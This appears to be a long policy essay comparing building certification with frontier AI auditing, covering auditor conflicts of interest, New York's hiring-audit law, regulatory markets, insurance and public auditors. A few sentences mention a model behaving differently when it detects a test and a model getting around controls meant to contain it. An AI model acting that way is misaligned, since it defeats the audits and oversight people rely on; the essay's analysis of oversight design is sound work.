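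In November 2026, Amodei also proposed placing evaluators inside the laboratories, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These evaluators would be more like clerks of works than building inspectors, because they could watch the work from day to day. He also wanted the government to be able to block risky training, and developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

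OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, but it called California's laws a step in the right direction, CIO Dive reports. A single national rule would also spare OpenAI from complying with several states' rules. Several technology trade associations, however, opposed SB 813 when it still included the commission and its two sets of standards, while AI safety groups supported it.

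Anthropic's framework would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer or major conflicts of interest. But each developer would still hire its own evaluator, so a strict evaluator could lose the next contract. Letting evaluators publish their findings would help, because outsiders could see if a developer replaced a critical evaluator with a milder one. Home buyers in Victoria and New South Wales rarely had a similar way to compare building certifiers.

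## How far do the lessons carry over from buildings to AI?

Most of the conditions that tempted building certifiers to be lenient also exist in AI auditing. However, AI auditors have far fewer clients, the models they check keep changing after approval, and nobody has settled how to test them. In other ways AI is easier to check, because a government can watch a handful of companies closely and an auditor can repeat a software test.

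### What the two trades have in common

Buildings and AI systems can both have faults that customers cannot see. A home buyer cannot see behind the plaster, and an office worker using a chatbot cannot see how the company trained it or which tests it failed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information. Even expert assessors may therefore not learn the exact test conditions or whether the company withheld a bad result. AI faults can also be hidden from their developers. A building crew that leaves out a fire barrier can see the gap, but a developer may not know that its model has a dangerous ability until somebody looks for it.

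Mistakes by building certifiers and AI auditors can both harm people who had no part in the contract. A certifier's mistake may injure a tenant twenty years later, and an auditor's may injure someone who has never used the model, such as a patient whose hospital shuts down after criminals use the model to attack its computers. Unlike that patient, a home buyer can at least visit the house and hire a surveyor.

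Expertise is scarce too. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from a group that campaigns for independent AI assessment, finds that expertise is split between people who understand auditing and people who understand how AI systems fail. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients struggle to tell which auditors can do the work. Brad Kane had the same trouble with certifiers in Canberra. Frontier developers employ experts, so they can judge an auditor's skill much better than Kane could, but this also helps them tell a thorough auditor from a lenient one.

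### When the developer writes the rules

Like a performance-based building code, AI rules leave the method open, and the audits that Illinois will require go a step further.

| Standard | Who sets the required result | Who chooses the method |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive building code | The state | The state |
| Performance-based building code | The state | The builder |
| Safety framework under the Illinois act | The developer, on subjects the state lists | The developer |

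New Zealand's inspectors had difficulty with the second row when they had to judge unfamiliar claddings, but they could still refuse a design because it would leak. An auditor who checks a company against the company's own framework has no such outside requirement to apply.

Auditing a company against its own safety framework can reward vague promises. Suppose one company promises 100 hours of outside testing for biological weapons risks before each release and does 90, while another promises "appropriate" testing and does 10. The auditor would have to note the first company's shortfall but might find nothing to report about the second, even though it tested far less. A company that expects an audit therefore has a reason to promise little or to word its promises vaguely.

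Publication partly limits this, because customers and journalists can compare one company's framework with another's. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to check companies against regulations and the industry's best practices, not only the companies' own policies, and to choose their own measures. That would bring an AI audit closer to the second row of the table, if someone wrote those practices down.

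### An auditor with five clients

A building certifier may work for hundreds of builders. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an auditor that specialises in those models will depend heavily on each company for business.

Suppose such an auditor brings in $10 million a year from five equal clients and normally makes a profit of $1.5 million. Losing one client would reduce its revenue by $2 million, or 20%. If it could not cut its costs quickly, its profit would become a loss of $500,000. A certifier with 200 equal clients would lose only 0.5% of its revenue if one left, which might have little effect on it.

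The earlier model of a certifier's incentives, in which reporting a fault pays if p × L > q × V, shows how much this matters. Suppose an auditor caught passing a serious fault loses its licence, and with it every client. L is then V multiplied by the number of clients, so V cancels out and reporting pays only if p is greater than q divided by the number of clients. The table uses the same q as before, a 50% chance that reporting the fault drives the client away.

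| Equal clients | Revenue lost with one client | Auditor reports the fault if the chance of being caught is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.25% |

An auditor with five clients would have to be 40 times as likely to be caught as a certifier with 200 for the threat of losing a licence to deter both equally. These figures are invented and leave out fines and damages, but they show why the threat works less well on a firm with few clients.

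A large accounting firm with thousands of other clients would have more to lose from a scandal, but its size might not help much if the partner in charge of AI work depends on the same five companies. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron and feared losing such a lucrative client. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts that Andersen's audits had not revealed.

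A small market also leaves a strict auditor with few potential clients. If one developer drops it, only four others remain, and they will probably have heard why. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that choosing from a narrow group of auditors can create a conflict of interest even when the auditor is formally an outsider. But a shortage of auditors can also protect them. If only three firms can do the work, a developer that dismisses one has two left to try, and both may be fully booked, so an auditor is less likely to lose the client by reporting a fault. This protection would weaken as more firms entered the market.

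### Changing models and unsettled tests

A building can change after a certifier approves the plans, as Australian flat buyers discovered, but its frame changes little once people have moved in. AI companies keep changing their models and the surrounding software after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading "within days or weeks". A company that updates its model every two weeks would release about 26 versions between yearly audits.

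This matters less for audits of a company's procedures, which change more slowly than its models. The Illinois audit mainly covers procedures. It may fairly assess whether a company keeps its promises but provide little information about the model version people are using today.

Building inspectors also have agreed ways to check much of the work, such as measuring a trench or counting the steel bars in it. AI evaluators often have to invent the test first. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she always has to work with the client to define a good result. Brown said AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, were the hardest to test. If the client has not built a way to repeat a test, an outside auditor may have to check the parts one at a time and then judge whether the whole is probably safe.

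Chowdhury and Brown sell these services, so they have little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses. When no accepted test exists, a client can steer an auditor towards an easy one, and leniency is harder to prove because critics can't point to a rule the auditor broke. Unlike a beam, a model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

Mistakes may also have different consequences in AI. New Zealand's insurers learned from leaking houses which buildings to avoid, though too late for many owners. Insurers can learn in the same way from frequent, limited AI failures such as faulty code or bad medical advice, but they could not if the first claim came from an engineered epidemic. For the most severe risks, liability and insurance are therefore even weaker substitutes for a strict audit than they were in building.

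### Where AI is easier to supervise

Close public supervision of every building is expensive because there are so many, but supervising frontier AI is a much smaller job. If a government assigned a permanent team of five officials to each of ten developers, at $300,000 a year per official, the total cost would be $15 million a year. Ten companies with the minimum revenue in the Illinois act would have a combined revenue of $5 billion, so a fee of 0.3% of revenue would pay for this.

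Recruiting those 50 people would be harder than paying for them. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments' expertise, capacity and speed. England's new regulator for high-rise homes also started with too few specialists, but a shortage of 50 experts is a much smaller problem than England's shortage of building inspectors.

Software is also easier to recheck than steel buried in concrete. If a developer keeps a copy of each version of its model, a second team can repeat an automated test months later without delaying anyone's work.

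Repeating a question is useful because a model can answer it differently each time. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 attempts, a single attempt has a 1% chance of revealing it. With 300 attempts, the chance rises to about 95%. Some checks remain expensive, such as those that need biologists or long tasks with many tools. Auditors also cannot tell from a stored model whether managers ignored a warning before releasing it, so they still need documents and interviews.

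### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to pay for their own AI audits. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or staff seeking promotion. Each year, they must hire an independent auditor to measure how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and publish a summary.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool with a lower one. The fine for breaking the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

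Few employers published audit reports or the notices they must give to applicants. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for these documents in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said the law did not apply to them.

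Some employers probably broke the law. Auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the audits. The researchers calculated that the fine for not posting an audit could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a published report of bias could help applicants or federal officials bring a case that would cost the employer far more.

### Did the auditors go easy?

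We can't tell from the audit reports whether auditors were lenient. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark. Lenient auditing could produce this pattern, but so could strict auditing if employers hid their bad reports.

A larger collection gives a different picture. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered 44 reports from the law's first 16 months, covering 116 audits by 11 auditors. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. A single report can contain dozens of ratios, so an audit may include one low ratio among many acceptable ones. Still, auditors were evidently willing to include unfavorable results in reports that their clients would publish.

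The quality of those numbers is a bigger concern. In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of real applicants' records, which the law allows when too few records exist. Some of these auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits couldn't show how the tool treats people.

Missing information was more common. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, an extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. The auditors did not create these gaps, because applicants don't have to state their race, and employers and software vendors hold the records. The law also allows audits to go ahead without the missing data. One auditor was more clearly at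 fault, because it announced that a tool had "passed" when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. None of that auditor's published audits recorded a failure, although clients may not have published any failures.

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 practitioners and experts and found many of the same pressures that building certifiers face. Some auditors also sold advice to the companies they audited, and two interviewees said advisory work paid better than helping with audits. Others thought an auditor should never advise a client. Some employers asked another of their own departments to do the audit and called it independent. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick data that gave "stellar results", but insisted that the firm would never do so. The interviews show that auditors had a motive and an opportunity to be lenient, but not how many were.

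Auditors also had trouble getting the data, because the law binds employers and the data often belongs to the vendor that made the tool. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city left auditors to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors even calculated the ratios differently. The most-selected group should have a ratio of exactly 1, and no group should have a higher one. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

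In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement. The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

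The 17 potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Some were therefore the auditors' responsibility and others the employers', but neither account gives the number of each. All 32 companies in the review had published an audit, so it doesn't show how many other companies should have published one.

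The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Citing limited resources, it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement, though their firm sells these audits and would benefit. By November 2026 the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

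Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, credits the law with creating a standard test and prompting some companies to manage their AI tools more carefully, but concludes that it failed to make hiring fairer.

Illinois has avoided some of New York's mistakes. Its audit duty depends on computing power and revenue, which are harder for a company to redefine than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. The audited company also built the model, so the auditor does not have to persuade a separate vendor to hand over data. But Illinois, like New York, lets the audited company hire the auditor and publish the result, and neither law sets a pass mark. Frontier auditors will also need far more judgement than a firm that divides one selection rate by another, so they will have more room to be lenient.

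### Is financial auditing a better comparison?

Supporters of AI auditing often compare it with financial auditing, which Fathom calls "perhaps the closest analogy", rather than with building inspection. Modern financial auditing began with an 1844 British law that required directors to give investors audited accounts, according to *Auditing of AI* (2024). Companies still pay their own auditors, and investors generally rely on the results.

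Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues use this precedent to answer the objection that AI companies have too many secrets to let outsiders in. An expert can examine confidential records and reach a conclusion that the public can use without seeing the records.

The precedent also offers a way to control auditors whom the client pays. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of American public companies, and barred those auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw accreditation. They would also standardise contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Some of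 them work for organisations that assess AI models, such as Apollo Research, and could gain from more demand for audits. Even so, they call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they check.

In some ways AI auditing resembles financial auditing more than building control. AI and financial auditors both deal with large companies that return every year, and both examine the organisation as well as its product, whereas a building certifier approves one building and moves on.

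But a company's accounts have to follow accounting standards that the company did not write. An Illinois developer writes its own framework, which is the weakest point of the Illinois audit, and the comparison with financial audits fails there. Financial auditors also examine a fixed set of books for a fixed period, as Fathom notes, while an AI model may change during the audit.

Financial and AI audits also have different readers. Investors lose money when a company's accounts are false, so they have a reason to want a strict auditor, much as a French building insurer wants a strict inspector. An AI developer's investors may profit from an early release and bear only part of the harm if the system goes wrong. The people most at risk may own no shares and have no say in who audits the company.

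Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. Research reviewed in *Outsider Oversight* suggests that auditors are more likely to favour a client if they hope to sell it other services. Familiarity has a similar effect, although an auditor who stays for years also learns more about the company. The accounting scholar Michael Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification", meaning it can reassure people without revealing much.

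American law made financial auditing stricter mainly after disasters. Congress passed its first securities acts in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash, but did not create a dedicated overseer for auditors until Enron failed almost seventy years later. Investors lost heavily, but the economy recovered and Congress could still change the rules. A government that waits for a comparable failure in AI may not be able to recover and change its rules afterward.

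## Who should choose and pay an AI auditor?

The American laws and bills on AI audits all let the developer choose and pay its own auditor. A government could have auditors chosen and paid in at least five other ways, and something similar to each has been tried or considered in building control.

| Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Closest building precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
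| The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Private certifiers in England and Victoria | A strict auditor can lose the client |
| A public body, after hearing the developer's preference | The developer | The interim system that England's panel proposed | It changes little if the body rarely refuses |
| A lottery among qualified auditors | The developer, at a set fee | Turkey since 2019 | It needs more auditors than audits |
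| A pooled fund | All developers, through a levy | The standard fee that England's panel proposed | Developers may control the fund |
| An insurer | The developer, through its premium | French building insurers, although the owner there hires the inspector | The largest losses are too big to insure |
| The government, which sends its own staff | Taxpayers, or developers through a fee | State inspectors in New South Wales | Experts are hard to recruit |

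### Regulatory markets and the IVO model

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for "regulatory markets", in which the government would decide what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its requirements. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, explain that private regulators could have stronger powers than ordinary auditors, such as imposing fines. The regulators would compete for companies' business, ideally by finding better ways to detect unsafe behaviour.

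Supporters doubt that a government can write good safety rules for frontier AI by itself. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, summarises their argument that officials understand the models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules go out of date as the technology changes. An essay in Fortune (2026) adds that a market for licensed verifiers would attract engineers to the work. More engineers would help. Four business groups told California legislators that the AI auditing trade was "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

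The IVO model is closely related. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a version called "private governance", and Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, turned it into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets the required outcomes and licensed experts compete to test whether AI systems meet them. Companies join voluntarily, in return for a mark of trust and a clearer legal position. But Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and it accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification.

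Fathom criticises OpenAI's policy proposals because developers would hire their own auditors. But under the federal draft that Fathom prefers, the developer would also hire its own independent verification organisation (IVO), from a list of licensed ones. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but the developer can still pick the most lenient of the rest.

### Can government oversight prevent a race to the bottom?

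When legislators first considered SB 813 in April 2025, the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that private certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. Supporters of regulatory markets reply that government oversight prevents this, because a private regulator that wins business by being lenient will miss the government's targets and lose its licence and its clients. In their view, private regulators can then compete only on cost and skill.

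This reply is convincing only if the government can measure the results. It probably can for common harms, such as bad medical advice, because a lenient regulator's clients would soon draw more complaints. It would have more trouble with rare disasters. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 1% chance. After ten years, the careful regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90% chance. Officials could learn very little from either record, and might not detect the leniency until a catastrophe happened.

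The government would have to recheck the private regulators' work to notice leniency earlier. A licensing system does not guarantee these checks. Victoria registered its private certifiers, but its regulator mostly audited council surveyors.

The first version of SB 813 would have made such supervision difficult. An applicant would have audited its own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not have changed its plan for certifying models. The only penalty for misconduct would have been losing official status. Fathom expected only a handful of organisations, including itself, to qualify, so removing one could have left a serious gap. The bill's author agreed to add rules on conflicts of interest in response to the committee's concerns.

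### Paying private regulators to stay vigilant

Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model to study how a government should reward private regulators. In the model, AI companies race in pairs to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work saves money and moves faster, but may cause a disaster and lose the prize.

The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. It has 50 regulators and 50 companies. Each regulator chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality regulator spends more and has some chance of catching an unsafe company, which it then slows down. A low-quality regulator never catches any. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how to behave.

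Without government money, regulators do low-quality work because it is cheaper. Paying every regulator the same amount does not help if the government cannot tell good ones from bad. Bova and colleagues compared two kinds of reward. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays unless the government finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected.

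Bounties pay regulators only for catching unsafe companies, so the income dries up once good regulators have deterred companies from taking risks. Regulators then cut their spending, and companies start taking risks again. Vigilant incentives pay regulators even when companies behave safely, so a regulator can earn a living by deterring unsafe behavior.

Suppose high-quality regulation costs $1 million more per company than low-quality regulation, and the government offers $2 million. If the company behaves safely, a bounty pays nothing and the high-quality regulator loses $1 million. Under a vigilant incentive, it receives the $2 million and comes out $1 million ahead. A low-quality regulator, whose client takes risks, keeps $2 million unless the government discovers what it missed. High-quality regulation is therefore more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. If the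 government offered $10 million, the chance would only need to be above 10%.

These figures are invented, but they show that vigilant incentives also depend on back-checks. Larger rewards can make up for weak checking, but Bova and colleagues warn that overly generous rewards may lead regulators to slow companies down when the risks are low. They found that regulatory markets handled this trade-off much better than direct government regulation when the risks were uncertain. But the government must monitor the market closely, and high-quality regulators must be good enough at catching unsafe companies to deter them.

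The model is theoretical and uses no data from real regulators. It also leaves out the main problem with client choice, which is that a company can punish a strict regulator by hiring another. This cannot happen in the model because it matches each company with a regulator and has the government pay the reward. The model therefore supports rewarding vigilance but does not show that a regulatory market works when companies shop for leniency. Frontier AI also has far fewer than 50 companies.

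### What California's payment rule leaves out

The final text of SB 813, which GovBuddy reproduces, lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates". Neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result, so a developer cannot offer a bonus for a good report or refuse to pay for a bad one. Underwriters Laboratories similarly charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed.

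The rule against tying an auditor's fee to its findings does not stop a developer from replacing the auditor after a critical report. Suppose an independent verification organization (IVO) charges $2 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years. Its fee for the first audit is $2 million whatever it finds, which complies with the law. But if a critical report makes the developer hire someone else, the IVO loses the other $8 million it expected.

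The law also bars an IVO from depending on the developer for its operations or management, and requires the state agency to consider whether financial relationships affect the IVO's judgement. It doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one developer, restrict the sale of other services to that developer, or specify who may dismiss the IVO. The law therefore leaves q, the chance of losing the client, and V, the client's value, largely unchanged in the earlier model.

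"Reasonable market rates" may also be too low. In Gujarat, the market price of an audit was well below the cost of a proper one. AI auditors do not yet have an agreed standard for how much work an audit involves, so a reasonable price is hard to determine. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two AI auditing bills partly because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

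The agency could close some of these gaps when it writes its criteria. For example, it could cap the share of income an IVO gets from one developer, or favour IVOs with multi-year contracts that the developer cannot cancel early.

### A lottery with six auditors

Assigning auditors by lottery removes the developer's choice of auditor. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues expect auditors to do good work if a public body appoints them and to be lenient if the audited company selects them, because in both cases they want to be chosen again. Under a pure lottery, neither good work nor leniency brings more business, so the public body still has to check quality and exclude bad auditors.

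A lottery also needs enough auditors. Suppose four AI developers each need one audit a year, and six qualified auditors each have the staff for one. Two of the six have a conflict of interest because they also advise AI developers. If the public body excludes both, only four auditors remain for the four audits, with none to spare.

| Rule for the two conflicted auditors | Auditors in the draw | Result |
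|---|---|---|
| Ignore the conflicts | 6 | 93% chance that at least one developer draws a conflicted auditor |
| Bar both from every audit | 4 | No conflicts, but no spare auditors |
| Bar each only from the developers it advises | 6 | No direct conflicts and two spare auditors, if each advises only one developer |

Barring both leaves no spare auditors, even though it looks safest. If one closes or loses its key staff, a developer goes without an audit, and no one is free to do back-checks. If the public body also stops auditors from returning to the same developer the next year, the number of ways to match them falls from 24 to nine, so developers can more easily guess which auditor they will get.

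Scarcity also weakens discipline. If one of the four auditors does poor work, the public body may hesitate to suspend it because that would leave a developer without an auditor. The auditors will know this, so the threat to take away a licence is no longer believable, which lowers L, the loss from being caught, in the earlier model.

Barring auditors only from auditing the developers they advise would keep the two firms that do advisory work available as backups for other developers. But a firm that advises one frontier developer may hope to advise the others, so some conflict remains. It might be better to pay these two firms enough to give up their advisory work, or to help the other four hire more staff.

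England's panel has proposed a milder arrangement for buildings, in which builders name a preferred inspector and a public body decides. In AI, this would let a developer keep an auditor who already understands its systems, but the public body would find it hard to refuse a developer's choice. Suppose only the four unconflicted auditors are available, and each developer names a different one. Refusing one developer would mean giving it an auditor that another developer had named, so at least two developers would lose their first choice, and approving every request would be much easier.

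### A fund that chooses and pays

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors so that they would not have to please any one company. It suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels used in the paper, this came to about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

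An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are acceptable, and would move assessors to a different company after a set period. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic's policy framework includes a related call for government or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer.

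A pooled fund lowers q because a developer that dislikes a critical report cannot dismiss the assessor. The fund can also more easily pay for work that no single company would choose to buy, such as back-checks or new testing methods.

The fund could become too friendly to the industry. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. If contributions were voluntary, companies could threaten to leave when the fund chose strict assessors. Assessors would then depend on an organisation that had to please all the developers. Rivals might want strict audits of one another, which would help, but they would all want to keep audits cheap and avoid delays.

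A fund financed by a compulsory levy, with a majority of independent board members, would reduce this danger. The fund would still be the only large buyer of frontier audits, so an assessor that fell out with it might have no other major client. If the fund published its reasons for each appointment, unfair treatment would be easier to spot.

### Letting insurers appoint the auditor

LawAI would require developers to buy liability insurance instead of choosing an IVO to audit them. The insurer would have its own money at risk, as French building insurers do, so it would have a reason to appoint a strict auditor.

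Trout (2026) gives a fuller version of the argument in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. AI developers are racing for market share, and safety research by one company also helps its rivals, so each has a reason to spend too little on it. An insurer that covers several developers would benefit from research that makes all of them safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from a larger insurance market, but completed the paper's research before joining and without the company's funding.

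Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout proposes a compulsory policy limited to catastrophic risks, ideally from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The rules would ban pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Otherwise, a large developer could set up its own insurer and go back to choosing its own auditor. A mutual could be too lenient with the developers that own it, though Trout argues that no single company would control its board.

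Insurers can sometimes judge rare risks well with very little data, as they did in the nuclear industry. Trout says that by the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one for every 20,000 years.

Many insurers, however, are trying to avoid AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. State regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Specialist insurers offer cover, but usually no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds.

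If a government made insurance compulsory and nobody sold enough of it, either developers would have to stop work or the government would have to suspend the rule. New Zealand's private certifiers lost their licences in a similar way when insurers withdrew. A mandate would therefore need to start with an amount that insurers were willing to cover, or come with a new mutual insurer to provide the coverage.

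CSIS thinks the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It recommends licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to give insurers that information. Insurers would need reliable auditors to set their prices, so insurance cannot simply replace auditors in the way LawAI hopes, though it could still change who appoints them.

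The size of the possible losses is harder to deal with. Trout notes that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide. An insurer that had promised to pay up to $300 million would bear only 3% of a loss that large. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the insurer's is only $3 million, so the insurer would have little reason to spend more than that on an audit that removed the risk.

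Several proposals aim to cover larger losses. Trout (2024) suggests a government scheme in which developers pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power it uses. Larger runs would cost more, but two companies using the same computing power would pay the same fee even if one were much more careful. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, in which investors receive regular payments but can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. CSIS proposes preparing a government backstop for losses too large for private insurers. All three could provide money for victims, but whoever bears the loss could appoint a strict auditor only if the scheme gave them that power.

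Insurers also care about how much they have to pay, which doesn't always match how much harm occurs. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because they could have been evidence of negligence. An auditor that reports only to the insurer could hide problems in the same way.

### A government auditor

Government auditors do not depend on developers for future contracts. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, including those for aviation, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where mistakes could cause severe harm, the information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the industry. The study did not measure whether public auditors do the work better.

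Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private firms could audit a company's management and security or test a model from the outside. This division would keep the most sensitive information among officials with security clearance and leave private firms the work that other industries already know how to do.

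Recruiting is the main difficulty for a public auditor. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees, though they call this a rough first estimate. AI companies compete for the same people, and an understaffed auditor could be as ineffective as the overloaded council inspector at Grenfell Tower.

Governments also have their own interests. A government may want its AI companies to beat foreign rivals, much as some New Zealand councils wanted to attract property developers, so it may pressure its auditors to approve a model quickly. A public auditor therefore needs protection from ministers as well as from companies.

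A government could start with a small public team that works alongside private auditors. In the lottery with four unconflicted auditors, this team could carry out back-checks or take over when an auditor dropped out. Having this team available would also make it easier to suspend an auditor for poor work.

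## What duties, powers and checks does an AI auditor need?

Even a fully independent auditor can achieve little if the audit comes after the model's release or if the auditor sees only the records that the developer chooses to show. Whoever chooses the auditor, the law also has to specify when audits happen, what the auditor may examine and what happens after a bad report.

The fullest proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing. Under this proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, because harm can come from weak security, bad management decisions or a model that only the company's own staff use. Audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The Illinois audit is much narrower and covers only the rules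 on catastrophic risk.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a single system. At the higher levels, the auditor accepts less of that information without checking it and examines more of the organisation. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

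Suppose a developer says that a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. A level 1 auditor might test the filter on a version of the model the developer provides. A level 2 auditor might also read the internal test records, interview the engineers and check whether staff can use the model without the filter. A level 4 auditor would have to establish that the developer had not prepared a special version for the test.

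Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also call for research and pilot projects to make audits at levels 3 and 4 possible, since nobody can yet carry them out.

The levels would help with the common objection that audits give false assurance. Many home buyers think a completion certificate guarantees more than it does, and a plain "audited" label on an AI model would invite the same mistake. But readers could easily mistake a level for a safety rating. A level describes the strength of the evidence, so a level 4 audit might establish beyond doubt that a model is dangerous.

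### When should audits happen?

A building inspector checks the steel before the crew pours the concrete. The equivalent times for an AI audit are before a major training run, before staff start using the new model, before its release and after any material change.

Before training, the auditor has no model to test but can review the plan, checking whether the company can protect the finished model from theft and which test results would make it pause. A check before internal use matters because a model can cause harm inside the company, for example by getting around the controls meant to contain it. Before release, the auditor can test both the model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes testing abilities and testing safeguards as the two stages of developers' own risk assessments, and thinks outsiders can help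 with both. But it wants outside assessment only "where appropriate", which leaves the timing to the developer.

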